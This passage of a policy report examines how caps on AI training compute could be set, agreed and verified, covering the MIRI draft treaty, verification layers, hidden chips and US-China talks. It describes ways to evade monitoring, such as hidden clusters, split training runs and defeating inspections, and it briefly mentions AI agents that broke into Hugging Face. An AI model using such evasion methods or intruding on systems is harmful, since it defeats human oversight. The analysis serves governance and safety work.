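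From 1996, civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. The government raised the threshold to 12,300 in 1999, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The threshold therefore rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

Ordinary computers were catching up with the limit, and American companies wanted to sell them without needing permission. In 1999 Apple boasted in advertisements that the US government classified its new Power Mac G4 as a weapon. Buyers could also link several permitted machines to do the work of a forbidden one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, concluded that controlling exports of individual machines was ineffective.

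Some of these problems would be smaller for a limit on AI training. A rule that counts all the operations in a training run still applies when a developer links many chips together, as long as officials can find out about the run. Far fewer companies can make advanced AI chips than could make fast computers in the 1990s. Faster chips don't reduce the number of operations that training takes, although they make those operations cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, well below most estimates of algorithmic progress.

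A safety limit would be harder to keep in another way. The government could respond to faster computers by raising the threshold, which pleased the companies selling them. To keep a dangerous AI ability out of reach, it would have to lower the limit as methods improved. At Tadepalli's rate, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ in five years. A hundred H100s can perform 10²³ operations in about a month, compared with the ten thousand needed to perform 10²⁵ in that time. Officials would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and many more companies would have a reason to object.

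### Could lifting a limit cause a sudden jump?

If companies kept buying chips while a limit was in force, they could train much larger models as soon as it ended. People who worry about this call the unused computing power an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire.

The possible jump is large. The compute used in the biggest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the available chips kept pace with that trend during a three-year cap, companies could train with 125 times the permitted amount once it ended:

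5³ = 125

After a complete three-year pause in training, developers could start using the extra compute and three years of better methods at the same time. Under a cap, they would already have used those methods in the models they were allowed to train, so the jump in capabilities could be larger after a pause.

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would also reduce investment and research and discourage people from entering the field, so companies could not carry on as if it had never happened. It accepts that a jump is more likely if only one input is held back while everything else continues. A cap on training runs fits that description, since companies could still buy chips to serve customers and hire researchers to improve their methods. The argument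 is therefore more convincing for a broad pause than for a narrow cap.

Developers would still need time to use the extra compute. The longest training runs take three months or more, and research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model in which four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress. In that model, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed development at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months if it resumed two years later. That is about twice as fast, which is worrying but far from instantaneous. *Cruxes for overhang* likewise expects a developer to make up some, but not all, of the lost ground after a pause.

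*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a model in which an early pause can reduce the total risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because progress is faster afterwards and developers spend less time with each risky AI model on the way to the next. This result assumes that the danger from rapid change rises only in proportion to its speed. If going twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, catching up quickly could increase the total risk.

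A government could reduce the danger by raising a limit in steps and testing the new models at each step. It could limit chip purchases as well as training runs. A purchase limit would be more disruptive, because hospitals and businesses rely on models that run on the same chips, but much less unused computing power would have built up by the time the limit ended.

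## Could a limit on everyone's computing power be agreed and verified?

Export controls leave American companies free to train whatever they like. A limit on everyone would need the consent of at least the United States and China, which together hold about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Inspectors could probably enforce a high limit if both governments let them into the data centres. A low limit would be much harder to enforce, because a developer could break it with a cluster small enough to hide. Neither government has proposed either kind of limit.

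### A draft treaty to halt frontier training

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so they want the world to stop moving towards it, possibly for decades. Their main rules are:

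| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be registered and kept in an inspected facility |
| Research into more efficient training or better AI chips | Restricted or banned |

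The ban starts well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took nearly ten times as much compute, and 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take either, so they chose a cautious limit that allows for better training methods. They also restrict research, because those methods would otherwise make the limit less effective. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a cap below current levels, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

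Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. By the draft's calculation, sixteen chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner could run small experiments without telling anyone, but would need a long time to break the ban.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council could tighten the compute limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Before any training run in the monitored range started, inspectors from both countries would check the code and data on site and approve the run in writing.

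A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and the same would apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters first.

### Verifying rules without stopping progress

Other designs would let AI development continue. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how governments could check compliance with almost any rule about large models. For example, two countries might agree to test every new frontier model for its ability to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and to fix any serious problem before releasing the model widely. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer had tested the model it actually released, and that it was not training another one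 in a secret data centre.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record traces of what the chip computed | Requires trust in the chip's supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Strong versions need new hardware around the chip |
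| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the activity measured | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

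Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself once complete. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers were fully independent, about one violation in 64 would escape all six. But a government that can frighten its engineers can weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the real chance of escape would be higher. The layers that rely on people are also the ones governments could use soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that the others could be circumvented until engineers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them.

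This plan covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. It would leave small companies and universities alone, and it would not require the United States and China to agree that AI is too dangerous to develop further. The two countries would still have to agree on which tests matter and what result is bad enough to delay a release.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) falls between the two. It proposes an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Developers would need a licence to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP and could not exceed 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. The agency could lower the cap as training methods improved.

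### From the factory to the data centre

*How to Catch a GPU*, a survey by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, lists the measures in eight such proposals:

| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Register of where chips are | 7 |
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Inspections of suspected sites | 6 |
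| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Caps on chip production | 2 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | 2 |
| Moving chips into monitored facilities | 1 |

The count for export controls is slightly low because Aguirre's plan also includes them. The proposals mostly focus on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about. Two of them, Aguirre's and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list no method for finding hidden chips.

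Verification would begin at the factories. Inspectors could compare counts from different stages of production, so a false count at one stage would be hard to hide. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if a memory maker delivers six million stacks for H200s, packaging should yield about a million chips, minus defective ones. Under the MIRI draft, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

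Most of these factories are in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a separate party to an agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, which may be harder because it built them to escape foreign control.

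A register would track each chip after production. Owners of large clusters would report the location, type and serial numbers of their chips, and update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would stay on the register until somebody certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and sell them. Members could usually trade chips with one another, but exports to non-members would be refused by default. Chipmaking equipment would need the whole council's approval, because a country that left the treaty could keep making chips with it for years.

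### Finding hidden chips

The register would miss chips sold before it existed and never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find the largest data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, so it is harder to identify. In the only study the survey cites, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

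How much this matters depends on the limit. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden cluster of H100s would need this long to break the two caps:

| Hidden H100s | What a satellite might see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site with its own substation | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Ordinary chillers | 4 weeks | 80 years |
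| 100 | A 12-metre container | 9½ months | 800 years |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break MIRI's limit in a month. Breaking Aguirre's limit within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide, though *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't rule it out for a determined government. So the limit that gives the most protection against unknown dangers is also the easiest to cheat on, and better training methods make this problem worse.

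The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. A first AI treaty could likewise cover only training runs that need a very large data centre. But a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would be ten times California's, so such a treaty might permit the models that worry its supporters.

Hidden chips become less useful as they age. If inspectors controlled all new production, a secret cluster could not replace its worn-out chips, and most of the danger would come in the treaty's first few years.

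### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting a data centre to slow cables, which would let it run existing models but make large training runs impractical.

This method is becoming less reliable. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using sites on different continents. One, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes. A developer could also disguise a large run as several smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could be split into 58 runs of 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Inspectors could catch this by comparing records from different sites, but only if they had all the records.

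If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can order it to switch off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the reliable last resort. It is technically reliable, but it may be politically difficult, because a disagreement over network data might mean shutting down a service that millions of people use.

MIRI's draft also assumes that existing models are safe to keep running. Scher and colleagues wrote that models in August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to the development of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that this would change if AI began to automate its own development. Such automation has since begun at Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would probably have to restrict how people use existing models as well. Those restrictions would be much harder to verify, because AI research and ordinary programming can look alike.

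### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Governments have tried to control a dangerous technology through its raw material before. In March 1946 a US panel led by David Lilienthal, working for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, published a plan for controlling atomic energy. The panel thought inspection alone would fail, because a country that legally owned uranium plants could divert material from them or seize them. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have time to respond.

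The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, while the United States wanted controls in place before it did so. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

MIRI's draft is less strict than the 1946 plan in one important way, because companies could keep and use their chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 similarly lets countries own reactors, which the IAEA inspects. That treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure with superintelligence could be as bad as a nuclear war.

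Chips are easier to control than uranium in some respects. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, while many countries have uranium. Chips also become outdated within several years, but enriched uranium stays usable for far longer.

In other respects, chips are harder to control than enriched uranium. They don't emit radiation that could reveal them to an inspector. They are already used throughout the economy, whereas hardly anyone had a civilian use for enriched uranium in 1946. A dangerous model can also be copied for almost nothing, while each new bomb needs more uranium.

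The number of sites to monitor need not be a problem if the limit is high. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a comparable number. But there may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the size of a site with 100 H100s, and MIRI's 16-chip rule would cover even smaller sites.

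### Power over everyone else

The MIRI draft would give the American and Chinese governments power over everyone else's AI. A British company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold, would need permission from both an American and a Chinese official, and either could refuse for commercial reasons. Ansari notes that countries with few chips already have little influence over computing rules, and most of them would have no vote on the council.

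Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Everyone else would be accepting a definite loss of independence to prevent a danger they doubt. Baker and colleagues would reduce the risk of abuse by applying the rules only to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

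The United States and China could also too easily block inspections of their own territory. A member that suspected a secret data centre could request an inspection, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. The host would then have to open the site within 24 hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Blocking an inspection would still look suspicious, and both countries could continue to use satellites and spies.

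### Lost benefits

A ban would stop useful models as well as dangerous ones. If the MIRI draft had taken effect in November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic probably could not have trained the models that later found weaknesses in internet cryptography. People would have lost that early warning, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face might not have existed either.

The draft would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Those exceptions would help where a specialised model is enough, but they would not make up for going without a better general-purpose model that turned out to be good at medicine without being trained for it.

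### Cheating and leaving

If one country pauses AI development and another doesn't, the first may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would give Chinese companies about six months to catch up. The gap in late 2026 was closer to three months, so the United States had a smaller lead to lose but also less time to notice any cheating by China.

A government that openly broke the treaty could do so quickly. OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 25 minutes and 10²⁷ in about 17 days. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. With AI chips, a government that expelled the inspectors could, before other countries agreed on sanctions, train a larger model than the treaty allowed. It would still need people who knew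 how to use the compute well, and the research ban is partly meant to keep that knowledge from advancing.

Destroying the chips would make a breach much slower, possibly by a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the chips' useful work. They rely instead on the threat of force, which might deter a small country, and they cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The threat is much less believable against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons.

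### Limits in American law

The US Senate would also have to approve such a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the government would have to carry it out within the limits of the Constitution. The Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override those limits.

Chip owners could argue that a ban on training takes the value of their property and that the Fifth Amendment entitles them to compensation. Their case would be weaker if they kept the chips and could still earn money from running models. Warrant requirements could also delay surprise inspections. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to get a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, and a court might not grant one within 24 hours. Congress could reduce this problem by making inspection a condition of operating a large data centre. The government already places resident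 inspectors in nuclear power plants.

The ban on research is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on publishing better training methods would affect far more people than the nuclear secrecy rule does.

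A limit on chips alone would be easier to defend, and the proposed SAFE AI Act would let a US agency require limits on the inputs to frontier development. The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles. But Chinese engineers would take a greater risk than American engineers by reporting a violation, so whistleblowers would probably reveal more about American cheating than about Chinese cheating.

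### How long the opportunity will last

All these proposals depend on a few companies making most advanced chips. That may no longer be true by the time secure on-chip meters are in wide use.

Governments could start with inspectors, registers, cameras and whistleblower programmes, which need little new technology. A register would be cheaper to begin now than after several more years of chip sales, and officials could use it to catch smugglers even if nobody ever agreed on a cap. The main drawback is that companies and governments would have to reveal how much compute they have.

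### Do export controls help?

Export controls have given the United States some of what a treaty would need, including a standard measure of chip speed, officials who know the supply chain, and knowledge of how smugglers work. Aguirre and the MIRI team would also reward countries for joining by giving them access to chips, so a country that now can't buy Nvidia's best chips could get them by accepting inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could eventually replace bans on whole countries, which would also let American companies sell more.

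But the controls encourage China to build a separate supply chain, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to access. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and very loose ones allow constant evasion. Smuggling also leaves hundreds of thousands of chips in China with owners who have learned to hide where they got them. An amnesty could bring many of these chips onto a register if the US government prioritized finding them over punishing the sellers.

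The stated aims of the two policies also conflict. The United States restricts chips to stay ahead, and a common limit would require it to stop trying to extend its lead. China has little reason to open its data centres to a government that might use what it learns to tighten the controls. The controls therefore help a treaty most if Washington is prepared to relax them in exchange for inspections. In November 2026 it tightened them three days before a summit, without publicly offering that exchange.

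### What the governments have agreed

When President Trump hosted President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly the same except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could keep disputes from escalating. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

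On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they did agree a human should always be involved in major military actions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

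These agreements resemble the early steps in the MIRI draft's possible sequence towards a full treaty. Next in that sequence, the two countries would tell each other in advance about large training runs and exchange confidential lists of their data centres. They would test inspections and negotiate limits only after that. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty within two months, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A modest agreement can therefore follow soon after an alert channel while a cap is still a long way off.

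On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year might be enough for common definitions and incident reports, but it is very short for a treaty with inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear weapons treaty in 1991.

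### Voters against data centres

Some American towns are already limiting compute, for reasons that have little to do with dangerous AI. Opponents of data centres were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

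These votes can delay a project or make it more expensive, but a company can usually build in another town or country. They don't limit how many chips it buys or what it trains on them. If enough places refused, some data centres might move to countries where inspectors would have less access. Still, the votes show that many people will accept limits on AI infrastructure when it affects them locally. A national politician who wanted a cap on compute might win more support by talking about electricity bills than about superintelligence.
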